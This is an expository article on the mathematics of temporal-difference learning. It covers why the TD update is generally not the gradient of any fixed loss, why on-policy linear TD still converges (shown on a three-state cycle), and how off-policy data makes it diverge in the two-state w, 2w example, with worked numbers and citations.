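# Temporal-difference learning: optimization toward a target that moves with the learner

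## How value learning works and what a loss surface would require

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect reward. A TD method estimates how much reward will follow a given situation, and corrects that estimate by comparing it with the one it makes one step later. Richard Sutton introduced the general method in 1988. Q-learning is a TD method, and so are the deep Q-networks that learned to play Atari games from screen images in the 2010s.

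Most machine learning uses a loss function, which assigns a number to every setting of a model's parameters. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this number fastest. This is usually pictured as walking downhill on a landscape. The landscape stays fixed during training, and much of the theory of training relies on that. A TD update looks like a downhill step when written out, but its target depends on the same parameters it adjusts, so each step also changes the target.

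### Values and the Bellman equation

Suppose a bakery tracks its customers monthly. Each customer is in one of two *states*, regular or lapsed. Each month the owner chooses an *action*, either posting the customer a voucher or doing nothing. The *reward* is that month's profit on the customer. The probabilities of the customer's state next month depend only on the present state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Under the policy of never posting vouchers, a regular customer brings in £12 a month and stays regular with probability 0.75, while a lapsed customer brings in nothing and becomes regular again with probability 0.25.

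How much is a regular customer worth? The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a pound next month count as γ pounds now, a pound the month after as γ², and so on. The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards from state s under the policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

Here R(s) is the expected reward in state s, P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. With γ = 0.8, the bakery has two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is £40 for a regular customer and £20 for a lapsed one. Substituting these values into the right side of the equation for a regular customer gives 12 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20) = 40, as required.

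The right-hand side can be computed for any guess at V. The *Bellman operator* is the rule that puts a guess into the right-hand side and returns the result as a new guess. From a guess of zero for both states it returns 12 and 0, and on a second pass 19.2 and 2.4. The larger of the two errors falls from 40 to 28 to 20.8, and it must fall because the operator is a *contraction*. If we apply it to two guesses, the rewards cancel in the difference between the results, which leaves γ times a weighted average of the old differences. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so each pass multiplies the worst error by at most γ.

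The argument for convergence so far uses a shrinking distance and no loss function. It assumes that the owner knows all the probabilities and keeps a separate number for every state. In practice, a learner usually has neither advantage.

### Waiting for the outcome, or bootstrapping

An owner who does not know the probabilities can learn from records. The *Monte Carlo* method waits for the rewards to arrive, adds them up with their discounts, and moves the estimate toward the total. The bakery's owner must wait 21 months before the remaining rewards carry less than 1% of the weight. The total also depends on many random events, so it varies a good deal from one customer to the next. But the target is calculated from observed rewards alone, without using any estimates.

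TD learning replaces the wait with a *bootstrapped target*, the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. The simplest version, TD(0), makes this update after each transition from s to s′ with reward r:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the bracketed term is the *TD error*, δ. Suppose the owner values a regular customer at £30 and a lapsed one at £10, and sees a regular customer spend £12 and then lapse. The target is 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 20, and the TD error is 20 − 30 = −10. With α = 0.1, the estimate for regular customers drops from £30 to £29. Methods between the two extremes use n real rewards before bootstrapping, which reduces the estimate's weight in the target to γⁿ.

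To choose actions as well as predict, a learner can keep a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Q-learning updates it by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The target assumes that the learner will act from then on by the *greedy policy*, which takes the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the learner in fact does next. With a table of values, Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

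In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) applies the method to a corridor of five cells. The episode ends at either end cell, and only entering the lower one gives a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and all values initially zero, the value of moving down from the third inner cell becomes 1 after the first episode. The second episode raises the value of moving down from the middle cell to 0.9, and the third raises the value of moving down from the first inner cell to 0.81. The target for that last move was 0 in the first two episodes and 0.81 in the third because the learner's estimate for the middle cell had changed, although the corridor had not.

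### The term that TD leaves out

A table is impossible when the states are, say, all the images a screen can show. The learner then computes values from a parameter vector w, as V(s; w), and a change in w can alter the values of many states together. The natural thing to minimise is the squared TD error:

½δ², where δ = r + γV(s′; w) − V(s; w)

Since w appears in two places, the gradient (the vector of derivatives with respect to w) has two terms:

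∇(½δ²) = −δ ∇V(s; w) + **γ δ ∇V(s′; w)**

TD learning drops the term in bold. It treats the target as a constant and differentiates only the prediction, which gives the *semi-gradient update*

w ← w + α δ ∇V(s; w)

The semi-gradient and full-gradient directions can differ a lot. For example, suppose a customer never lapses and a single parameter w gives the customer's value. The target is 12 + 0.8w, and the correct value is 60. At w = 30, the TD error is 6, and the semi-gradient direction is +6. Including the dropped term would subtract 4.8, leaving +1.2. Both directions point toward 60, but TD moves there five times as fast.

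Speed is one reason to drop the term. A less obvious reason is that the full gradient can lead to the wrong answer. When transitions are random, the squared TD error penalises the unavoidable scatter of the next state's value as well as mistakes in the estimate, so a learner can reduce the scatter by moving its value estimates closer together. In the two-state bakery, which sees regular and lapsed customers equally often in the long run, the squared TD error is smallest at values of about £34.30 and £25.70, whereas the true values are £40 and £20.

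Averaging over next states before squaring fixes this. It gives the mean-square Bellman error, whose minimum is the true value function when values are stored in a table. But the gradient of this error multiplies two averages over the next state, and an unbiased estimate of that product needs two independent next states drawn from the same starting point. Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, call this "hardly implementable in most real applications". The bakery's records contain only one April for each customer's March, so they can't provide the second sample.

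### A surface that lasts for one step

Although TD does not descend the squared TD error, each of its steps does descend something. Separate the two roles of the parameters, and write w̄ for the copy that computes the target. The *frozen-target loss* is

L(w; w̄) = ½ E[(r + γV(s′; w̄) − V(s; w))²]

where E averages over the transitions in the data. With w̄ held still this is ordinary regression, and L is a genuine surface over w. At the point w = w̄, its downhill direction in w is exactly the expected TD update. Standard TD learning, as Lee and He describe it, sets w̄ equal to w, takes one sampled gradient step on L, and sets w̄ equal to the new w. *Fitted iteration* goes all the way to the bottom of L before it recomputes the target, and a target network, which a later section takes up, holds w̄ still for some number of steps in between.

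For the customer who never lapses, setting w = w̄ = 30 gives a target of 36, so the surface has its bottom at 36 and the loss is ½ × 6² = 18. One step with α = 0.1 takes w to 30.6 and lowers the loss to 14.58. Replacing w̄ with 30.6 then moves the target, and with it the bottom of the surface, to 36.48. This raises the loss to 17.29, undoing 2.71 of the step's 3.42 reduction. Fitted iteration from the same start moves w to 36, then 40.8, then 44.64. Each move reaches the bottom of the current surface, but updating w̄ then moves the bottom again. Both procedures approach 60, where the target and the prediction agree.

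*TD Convergence* (2023) analyses TD learning as a sequence of optimisation problems, each of which depends on the output of the one before. Whether the sequence converges depends on how much progress the learner makes toward the current minimum relative to how far the minimum moves in response. In the example, the minimum moves by 0.8 for every unit that w̄ moves, so the sequence converges. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) proves a version of this for wide two-layer neural networks with added noise and regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). If the learner relaxes toward the frozen minimum at a rate greater than a constant measuring the target's sensitivity, learning converges exponentially fast to a single solution. The noise and penalty that ensure convergence also shift the solution away from the true values, by an amount that the paper bounds.

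### What a fixed surface would be

A surface that lasts for one step is a weak thing to reason with. The stronger claim would be that some other function, perhaps one that nobody has thought to write down, stays fixed throughout learning and has the TD update as its downhill direction everywhere. Let g(w) be the expected update at w, averaged over the data. A *potential* is a function U of the parameters alone with

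g(w) = −∇U(w) for every w

"A fixed loss surface" means a potential in this sense. If one exists, a learner that follows the expected update in small enough steps keeps reducing the loss until it stops moving, so it cannot loop back to where it started.

One can test for a potential without having to guess it. If g is the negative gradient of U, then the derivative of the i-th component of g with respect to the j-th parameter is a second derivative of U with its sign reversed. For a smooth function the order of differentiation makes no difference, so

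∂gᵢ/∂wⱼ = ∂gⱼ/∂wᵢ for every pair i, j

In other words, the *Jacobian* of the update, the matrix of all these derivatives, must be symmetric. If the update is smooth and defined at every w, a symmetric Jacobian also guarantees that a potential exists. Every smooth one-parameter update, including the example above, meets this condition because there are no cross-derivatives to compare. With two or more parameters, the condition can fail.

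According to Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, the TD matrix is typically not symmetric. The next section gives a numerical example with a three-state cycle. This asymmetry rules out a potential, but it does not rule out a *Lyapunov function*, which is a less strict requirement: a quantity that falls along every learning trajectory even though the update is not its gradient.

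### Linear features and where the data come from

The test is easiest to carry out when values are linear in the parameters. Give each state a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and let V(s; w) = φ(s)ᵀw, a weighted sum of them. The gradient of the prediction is then just φ(s), and the expected update takes the form

g(w) = b − Aw, with A = Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ and b = Φᵀ D R

The rows of Φ are the states' features, D is a diagonal matrix of how often each state appears in the data, P holds the transition probabilities, R holds the expected rewards, and I is the identity matrix. The Jacobian of the expected update is −A everywhere, so a potential exists exactly when A is symmetric. The expected update is zero when the parameters w satisfy Aw = b, and these parameters are called the *TD fixed point*.

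The fixed point generally fits the true values less closely than the features allow. Bhandari and colleagues show that when the data come from the policy being evaluated, the fixed point's root-mean-square error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest achievable with those features. That factor is 1.67 at γ = 0.8 and about 7 at γ = 0.99.

P describes the policy that the learner wants to evaluate, and D describes the data, which may come from a different source. In *on-policy* learning, the policy being evaluated also generates the data, so D holds the long-run frequencies with which it visits the states. In *off-policy* learning, the data come from another policy, an old log, or a designer who picks the states by hand. Suppose the bakery has records only from years when it posted vouchers. The owner can still evaluate the no-voucher policy by weighting each recorded month according to how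 likely that policy was to take the recorded action, relative to the policy the bakery followed. The weights correct P, the probabilities of what happens next, but leave D as it is in the log. Q-learning is off-policy because it evaluates the greedy policy on data from a learner that also explores.

If each state has its own value estimate, D affects only the speed of learning, provided every state is visited. If states share parameters, D also affects where the fixed point lies and whether learning converges to it or diverges. The example of two states valued w and 2w will show the effect on convergence.

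D and P also determine whether A is symmetric. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) notes that the on-policy update is an exact gradient in the special case where the chain is *reversible*, meaning that in the long run it makes each transition as often as the opposite one. Any chain that keeps moving between two states is reversible, including the bakery's, because it must return to a state before leaving it again. An on-policy counterexample therefore needs at least three states.

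### Movement from inside and from outside

Targets can also move because the environment changes. If a rival opens across the street and the monthly profit from a regular customer drops from £12 to £8, the correct value changes, and a Monte Carlo learner has to follow it just as a TD learner does. This change would happen even if nobody were learning, and one could write down each month's loss function without knowing the learner's parameters.

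In TD learning, the frozen-target loss changes from step to step even when the rewards, transition probabilities, policy and sampling frequencies stay fixed, because w̄, the weights used to compute the target, changes. If the learner stops updating, the loss surface stops changing too. At the TD fixed point the expected update is zero, whereas a learner in a changing market has to keep adjusting for as long as the market changes.

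This distinction is less clear when an agent acts on its own estimates. When an update changes which action looks best, the agent behaves differently, and P and D change along with the target. The learner causes these changes too, but indirectly, through its interaction with the environment. The next cases keep the policy fixed, so only w̄ moves the surface.

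## Three states in a cycle: no loss surface, yet learning converges

The smallest on-policy example without a potential has three states arranged in a circle. At each step the chain either stays where it is or moves to the next state, each with probability ½, going from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and each state has its own parameter, so V(1) = w₁, V(2) = w₂ and V(3) = w₃. Every reward is zero, so the true values are all zero and the learner's path depends only on how its estimates affect one another.

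### Two mirror entries that differ

Because each state has its own parameter, the feature matrix Φ is the identity and drops out of A = Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ. The chain spends a third of its time in each state, so D is one third of the identity and A = ⅓(I − 0.9P). Each diagonal entry is ⅓(1 − 0.9 × ½) = 0.183. The entry linking a state to the next is −⅓ × 0.9 × ½ = −0.15, and the entry linking it to the previous state is zero.

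| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row for w₁ | 0.183 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Row for w₂ | 0 | 0.183 | −0.15 |
| Row for w₃ | −0.15 | 0 | 0.183 |

The expected update is g(w) = −Aw. State 1 can lead to state 2, so w₂ enters the target for w₁, and ∂g₁/∂w₂ = 0.15. State 2 never leads directly to state 1, so ∂g₂/∂w₁ = 0. If g had a potential, these two derivatives would be equal, so it has none.

Adding up the update around a square leads to the same conclusion. If the update were the downhill direction of some surface U, its total along any path would equal the drop in U, so its total around a closed loop would be zero. The square keeps w₃ at zero and takes (w₁, w₂) from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). The four sides contribute −0.092, 0.058, 0.092 and 0.092, which add up to 0.15, so no such surface exists.

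In 1993, Barnard published the general result that the TD update is not the gradient of any function. Maei gives a short version of the argument in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms* (2011). If the linear TD update δφ, where φ holds the features of the current state, were the gradient of some function J, then its derivatives would be the second derivatives of J, which must not depend on the order of differentiation. But the derivative of the j-th component with respect to the i-th parameter is (γφ′ᵢ − φᵢ)φⱼ, where φ′ holds the features of the next state, and this expression changes when i and j are swapped.

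That argument is about a single sampled transition, and asymmetries in single transitions can cancel in the average, so the test has to use A. They cancel in the two-state bakery because its chain is reversible. *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization* (Schaul, Antonoglou and Silver, 2013) illustrates TD's lack of a gradient with a two-state chain and describes its expected update as having substantial curl, a tendency of the arrows to circulate. But the curl of a two-state example with one parameter per state is exactly zero if the updates sample each state as often as the chain visits it. On the three-state cycle the asymmetries don't cancel, because one sixth of all transitions go from state 1 to state 2 and none go from state 2 to state 1.

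### The inward spiral

The eigenvalues of A describe how errors shrink. Let S be the matrix that replaces each state's value with that of the next state. Then A = ⅓(0.55 I − 0.45 S), and the eigenvalues of S are the three cube roots of 1, namely 1 and −½ ± 0.866i. Substituting them gives the eigenvalues of A:

0.033 and 0.258 ± 0.130i

The first eigenvalue corresponds to an error that all three states share. This error shrinks at a rate of 0.033 per unit of learning time, where one unit is 1/α updates. The complex pair corresponds to errors that differ between the states and sum to zero. These shrink at a rate of 0.258 and rotate by 0.130 radians per unit of time.

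Suppose the learner starts with estimates of 2, −1 and −1 for states 1, 2 and 3. The expected updates are then −0.517, 0.033 and 0.483. States 2 and 3 have the same wrong value, but state 3 rises more than fourteen times as fast because it leads to the overvalued state 1. With α = 0.1, after about 160 expected updates the estimates are roughly −0.02, −0.02 and 0.03. State 3 is now overvalued, and state 2 will be next. The overestimate moves around the cycle in the opposite direction to the transitions because TD passes value from each state to the states that lead to it.

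In the 160 updates the overestimate takes to go once around the cycle, the error shrinks to about four millionths of its original size, so a plot of the spiral would show little more than the first bend. An error shared by all three states shrinks much more slowly, and more than half of it remains after 160 updates.

For disagreements, the update always points 26.7° to the same side of the straight line to zero. Schaul and colleagues built artificial test problems that imitate bootstrapping by rotating gradient vectors through a fixed angle, and for disagreements this imitation is exact.

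Waiting for more rewards before bootstrapping reduces the angle to 9° with two-step targets and to zero with three-step targets. After three steps the chain is back at its starting state with probability 2/8 and at each of the others with probability 3/8, so the asymmetry is gone and the update has a potential. With four-step targets, the update rotates by 2° in the opposite direction. In *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) similarly find that, in general, longer targets bring the update closer to a gradient and make their sufficient condition for convergence exponentially easier to meet. Whether learning on the cycle has a loss surface therefore depends on how soon the learner bootstraps as well as on the chain.

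### Changing the metric does not help

An asymmetric matrix does not quite rule out every kind of descent. "Steepest" depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings, and Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard, in *Gradient Flow Approximations in Temporal Difference Learning*, point out that a gradient flow is always a gradient flow with respect to some metric. Suppose a learner descends an ordinary surface but uses a larger step size for one parameter than for another. Its update matrix will usually be asymmetric, and it is still going downhill. In general such a learner follows

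dw/dt = −G⁻¹ ∇U(w)

where G is a symmetric positive definite matrix that defines the metric. Could the cycle's update have this form for some clever choice of G and U?

The learner's update cannot be gradient descent on a surface U under a different metric G, because its matrix has complex eigenvalues. Near a resting point w*, the gradient of U is approximately H(w − w*), where H is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent under G would therefore have the update matrix G⁻¹H. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as G^(−½) H G^(−½), which are real because that matrix is symmetric. A learner descending a surface under a different metric can approach the bottom along a curve, but it cannot keep circling it. The argument still holds if G varies smoothly, because ∇U is zero at w* and the variation in G has no first-order effect there.

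Niu, Bi and van Wyk (2026), in *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning*, apply the same test to a network whose physical response carries the error signals. They construct feedback for three outputs that turns the path sideways while the error driving the update falls at every moment. As in the cycle, the complex pair of eigenvalues rules out a smooth gradient flow near the resting point.

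Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard look for a slight change of coordinates that turns the TD dynamics into a gradient flow plus a remainder of order h², where h measures the size of the antisymmetric part of A. For linear features, such a change exists whenever the symmetric part of A has distinct eigenvalues. In the cycle, the symmetric part has the eigenvalue 0.258 twice, and the rotation takes place entirely within the corresponding eigenspace, so the equation for the change of coordinates has no solution.

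### Why learning converges anyway

*Temporal difference learning revisited* attributes TD's instability and narrow range of convergence to the fact that it is not true gradient descent. Maei is more careful, noting that methods that only resemble gradient descent can still be guaranteed to converge, and that the asymmetry does not show that linear TD can diverge.

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that, under certain conditions, the parameters of on-policy TD with linear features converge with probability one from any starting values. For a finite chain, the theorem requires that every state can eventually reach every other, that the chain has no fixed period, and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum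 of their squares is finite.

The central step concerns averaging. Measure a list of errors x, one per state, by

‖x‖² = Σ d(s) x(s)²

where d(s) is the fraction of time that the chain spends in state s. Multiplying x by P replaces each state's error with the average error of its possible next states. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Weighting by d(s) and summing over the states therefore gives at most Σ d(s′) x(s′)², because a chain that starts with frequencies d still has frequencies d one step later. Hence ‖Px‖ ≤ ‖x‖. It follows that

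xᵀ D (I − γP) x ≥ ‖x‖² − γ ‖x‖ ‖Px‖ ≥ (1 − γ) ‖x‖²

Let x be the difference between the values at w and at the TD fixed point w*. The left-hand side becomes (w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*), which the inequality shows is positive unless w = w*. Since the expected update is −A(w − w*), it always has a component toward w*. A standard theorem on noisy iterations extends the result from the expected update to the sampled one.

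The antisymmetric part of A contributes nothing to (w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*), because it moves the parameters at right angles to w − w*. Convergence therefore depends only on the symmetric part, whose eigenvalues on the cycle are 0.033, 0.258 and 0.258, all positive. The smallest equals (1 − γ)/3, so an error that is equal in all three states attains the lower bound.

### Splitting a gradient

The inequality guarantees progress, but it doesn't explain much about why that progress occurs. Rui Liu and Alex Olshevsky offered an explanation in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*. They consider a quadratic f(w) = (w − w*)ᵀ M (w − w*), where M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. A linear function B(w − w*) is a *gradient splitting* of f if B + Bᵀ = 2M. Half the true gradient, M(w − w*), is one splitting, and adding any antisymmetric matrix to M gives another. All splittings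 of f have the same inner product with w − w*, so a step against any of them makes the same progress along the line to w*.

A splitting has the same inner product with the direction to the solution as half the gradient does. Liu and Olshevsky describe the two as having the same angle to the solution, which is not strictly correct. From estimates of 2, −1 and −1 on the cycle, half the negative gradient of f points directly at zero. The TD update points 26.7° away from that direction but is 12% longer, so the inner products are equal.

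For on-policy linear TD, the quadratic is

f(w) = (1 − γ) ‖V_w − V_w*‖² + γ ‖V_w − V_w*‖²_Dir

The second term uses the *Dirichlet seminorm*, which measures how much the error changes from one state to the next:

‖x‖²_Dir = ½ Σ d(s) P(s′|s) (x(s′) − x(s))²

The formula follows from writing I − γP as (1 − γ)I + γ(I − P). The first part gives the ordinary squared error. Expanding the square in the definition shows that the second part gives the Dirichlet term, again because d is stationary. The inequality in the convergence proof amounts to dropping the Dirichlet term.

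On the cycle, errors of 1, 1 and 1 have a mean square of 1 and no Dirichlet term, so f = 0.1. Disagreements with the same mean square give f = 0.775, so the learner removes them 7.75 times as fast as a shared error. Raising γ to 0.99 cuts the rate for a shared error from 0.033 to 0.0033, but the rate for disagreements only falls from 0.258 to 0.251. Liu and Olshevsky use this difference in a variant of TD that estimates the average value separately. In the bound for their variant, the factor that grows as γ approaches 1 multiplies only a term that becomes negligible in long runs.

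### When TD is exactly a gradient

For some chains the quadratic is a real loss surface. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that if the chain is reversible, the expected TD update is exactly half the downhill gradient of

(1 − γ) ‖V_w − V‖² + γ ‖V_w − V‖²_Dir

where V is the true value function. The full gradient of this error contains two kinds of cross-term. One combines the derivative at the current state with the error at the next state, and the other combines the derivative at the next state with the error at the current one. TD includes only the first. In a reversible chain the transitions from s to s′ and from s′ to s are equally frequent, so the two kinds have the same average, and including one of them is enough.

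The theorem covers linear approximators and nonlinear ones such as neural networks. With nonlinear approximators, on-policy TD can diverge when the chain is irreversible. The theorem also has a version for γ = 1, where the usual contraction argument fails. In this version, the average reward is subtracted from each reward.

Reversibility is a demanding condition, though. In the long run, the agent must make each move as often as its reverse. A random walk on a map of two-way streets meets this condition, and Ollivier sees navigation problems of this kind as the main application. The condition fails if the agent spends fuel it can't recover. Reversibility also depends on the environment, so in general one can't check it from the policy alone.

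### One quadratic, three paths

We can test whether f restores a loss surface for the irreversible cycle by comparing three chains. The first is the original cycle. The second runs the other way, from 1 to 3 to 2. The third stays put with probability ½ and moves to each neighbour with probability ¼, which makes it reversible. All three have the same stationary distribution, true values and symmetric part of A, so they have the same f.

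Suppose a learner starts on each chain with estimates of 2, −1 and −1. The overestimate passes from state 1 to state 3 on the original cycle and to state 2 on the reversed cycle. On the two-way chain it stays at state 1 and shrinks in a straight line. In every case f starts at 1.55 and falls at the same rate. Knowing f and the starting point is enough to predict where each learner will finish and how quickly its error will shrink, but not which state it will overvalue along the way.

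The convergence proof's Lyapunov function is ½|w − w*|², half the squared distance between the parameters and the fixed point. It falls at rate f(w). On the cycle, f also falls, so it is a Lyapunov function too, but this isn't guaranteed in general. If two features describe the cycle's two independent disagreements and one feature is ten times the size of the other, then from some starting points f rises for a while, even though the distance to w* keeps shrinking.

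Both quantities are also centred on w*, so one must already know w* to calculate them. But one can compute an ordinary training loss from the data before learning begins and use it to compare any two parameter settings.

### Where learning stops

Each state in the cycle has its own parameter, so the TD fixed point is the true value function. To see what happens with fewer parameters, suppose that states 2 and 3 share one estimated value and that every step starting in state 1 gives a reward of 1. With this reward, the true values of states 1, 2 and 3 are 4.02, 2.69 and 3.29.

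| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4.02 | 2.69 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Best fit | 4.02 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.244 |
| TD fixed point | 4.19 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 0.273 |

The best fit gives state 1 its exact value and gives the other two states the average of their values. TD gets state 1 wrong even though that state has its own parameter. The chain moves from state 1 to state 2, whose value estimate, shared with state 3, is too high, and bootstrapping carries part of that error into the target for state 1.

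The fixed point satisfies the *projected Bellman equation*. Apply the Bellman operator to the values at w*, replace the result with the closest values that the features can represent, and the outcome is the values at w* again. "Closest" here means the smallest squared error weighted by d. Brandfonbrener and Bruna give a formula that makes the comparison with the best fit easy. With K = D(I − γP), the TD fixed point is

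w* = (Φᵀ K Φ)⁻¹ Φᵀ K V

and replacing K with D gives the best fit. When the chain is reversible, the fixed point is itself a best fit, but under Ollivier's mixture of value error and Dirichlet error.

The bound that Bhandari and colleagues give for the fixed point's error takes only a few lines to derive. Let e be the error of the fixed point and e₀ the error of the best fit, both root-mean-square errors weighted by d. The line from the true values to the best fit is perpendicular to everything the features can represent, so by Pythagoras e² equals e₀² plus the squared distance between the best fit and the fixed point. That distance is at most γe, because the Bellman operator shrinks differences by γ and the projection cannot enlarge them. So e² ≤ e₀² + γ²e², which rearranges to

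e ≤ e₀ / √(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9 the factor is 2.29, and the actual ratio in the example is 1.12. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original theorem had the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at the same γ. They credit the sharper version to V. Papavassiliou in a footnote.

Their analysis also covers TD(λ), which averages targets of different lengths and gives more weight to the longer ones as λ rises from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the factor falls from 2.29 at λ = 0 to 1.74 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. At λ = 1 there is no bootstrapping, and the expected update is steepest descent on the squared distance to the true values.

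These bounds, like the convergence proof, require that P does not enlarge errors when they are weighted by d. This holds because d is the chain's stationary distribution, and it can fail when the states appear in the data in other proportions.

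## Two states valued w and 2w: how off-policy updates diverge

TD can diverge with only two states and one parameter. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The learner estimates the states' values as w and 2w. Both true values are zero, so w = 0 represents them exactly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published the example in 1996 for fitted iteration, which multiplies w by 6γ/5 on each pass. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues work through it with plain TD in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018).

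### The two updates

In state 1 the prediction is w, the target is 2γw and the feature is 1, so an update changes w by

α(2γ − 1)w

If γ is above ½, this change has the same sign as w and takes it further from zero. In state 2 the prediction is 2w, the target is again 2γw and the feature is 2. The update there changes w by

−4α(1 − γ)w

which is always toward zero. A learner that updates only state 1 never makes this correction. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it multiplies w by 1.08 every time.

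If half the updates go to each state, the expected change per unit of step size is the average of the two:

½[(2γ − 1) − 4(1 − γ)]w = ½(6γ − 5)w

When γ > 5/6, this is positive and w grows. The table shows a learner that alternates between the states, starting from w = 10 with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

| Update | State | Prediction | Target | TD error | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.00 | 18.00 | 8.00 | 10.80 |
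| 2 | 2 | 21.60 | 19.44 | −2.16 | 10.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.37 | 18.66 | 8.29 | 11.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 22.39 | 20.16 | −2.24 | 10.75 |

After 200 updates, w is about 370. A smaller step size only slows the growth, because the expected update multiplies w by 1 + 0.2α, which exceeds 1 for every positive α.

The updates diverge because raising the prediction for state 1 raises its target even more. In the first row, the prediction rises from 10 to 10.8 and the target from 18 to 19.44, so the gap grows from 8 to 8.64. State 2's target is 90% of its own prediction, so its error is small and its updates lower w only slightly.

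The example has only one parameter, so its expected update has a potential. At γ = 0.9 with equal updates, the potential is U(w) = −0.1w², an upside-down parabola that peaks at the correct answer, w = 0. The expected update is gradient descent on U, which has no minimum, so it moves any nonzero w further and further from 0. The three-state cycle converged without a potential, so having a potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence.

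### Removing one part at a time

In the 2018 edition of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. The example has all three because the two states share a parameter, the targets use the learner's own estimates, and half the updates go to state 1, although the chain leaves that state after one step and never returns. Removing any one of the three stops the divergence.

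| Version, with γ = 0.9 | Expected update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shared w, one-step targets, equal updates | +0.2w | Diverges |
| On-policy frequencies | −0.42w | Converges |
| Full returns | −2.5w | Converges |
| Two-step targets | −0.07w | Converges |
| Separate table entries | Slowest error shrinks at rate 0.05 | Converges |

State 1 appears regularly in the on-policy data if state 2 ends the episode with probability 0.01 and each new episode starts in state 1. An average episode then updates state 1 once and state 2 a hundred times. The update to state 1 contributes +0.8w and each update to state 2 contributes −0.436w, for an average of −0.42w per update. The chance of ending makes little difference by itself, since if both states are updated equally often, the average is still +0.18w and w diverges.

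Using full returns as targets removes the bootstrapping. All the rewards are zero, so every target is zero, whatever w is. State 1 contributes −w to the update and state 2 contributes −4w, so the learner converges however it divides its updates between the two states.

Using n-step targets can prevent divergence while still bootstrapping. γⁿ then replaces γ, and updating both states equally often converges if 6γⁿ < 5. Two steps are enough at γ = 0.9, since 6 × 0.81 = 4.86. At γ = 0.99, it takes 19 steps.

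When a table stores each state's value separately, an update to state 1 can't raise the value of state 2. The value of state 2 shrinks toward zero as the learner updates it, and the value of state 1 follows. If the learner updates only state 1, starting from values of 10 and 20, state 1 settles at 18. That value is wrong because the learner never corrects state 2, but it doesn't grow without bound.

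### What the convergence proof loses

The on-policy proof relied on weighting states by the chain's long-run frequencies. Under those weights, replacing each state's error with the average error over its next states cannot increase the mean square error. This no longer holds when the two states are weighted equally. Both states lead to state 2, so errors of 1 and 2 become 2 and 2, and the mean square rises from 2.5 to 4.

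The learner makes progress only if xᵀD(I − γP)x is positive, where x holds the errors. For errors of 1 and 2 with equal weights, this expression is 2.5 − 3γ, which is negative when γ is above 5/6. When D does not match P, the symmetric part of A can fail to be positive definite. Changing the parameters in some direction then raises the targets more than the predictions, when each state is weighted by its share of the data.

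At γ = 0.9, w grows if more than a third of the updates go to state 1. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 4%. Logged data can easily have such proportions. Suppose the policy that produced the data went back from state 2 to state 1 four times in five, while the learner is evaluating the policy of staying in state 2. Weighting the recorded transitions, as with the bakery's records, still leaves state 1 with four ninths of the data. At γ = 0.9, the expected update is then +0.13w, so the estimate diverges.

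*Dynamic discrete choice* models, which economists use to infer preferences from observed decisions, can have the same mismatch. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a TD method for these models whose targets assume a fixed reference action in each state. The people in the data chose other actions too, so the on-policy guarantee doesn't cover the method. The note illustrates the danger with a two-state example in which zero is the correct value but also a *repelling equilibrium*, meaning the learner moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

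Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, state that for any sampling frequencies that differ from the long-run frequencies, there is a chain with those long-run frequencies and a set of linear features for which TD diverges. This requires γ to be close enough to 1, because at any fixed γ a small enough mismatch is harmless. Kolter's *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) gives a safe margin by showing that averaging over next states can enlarge the weighted error by at most a factor κ. Here κ = √(r_max / r_min), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ratios of a state's long-run frequency to its frequency in the data.

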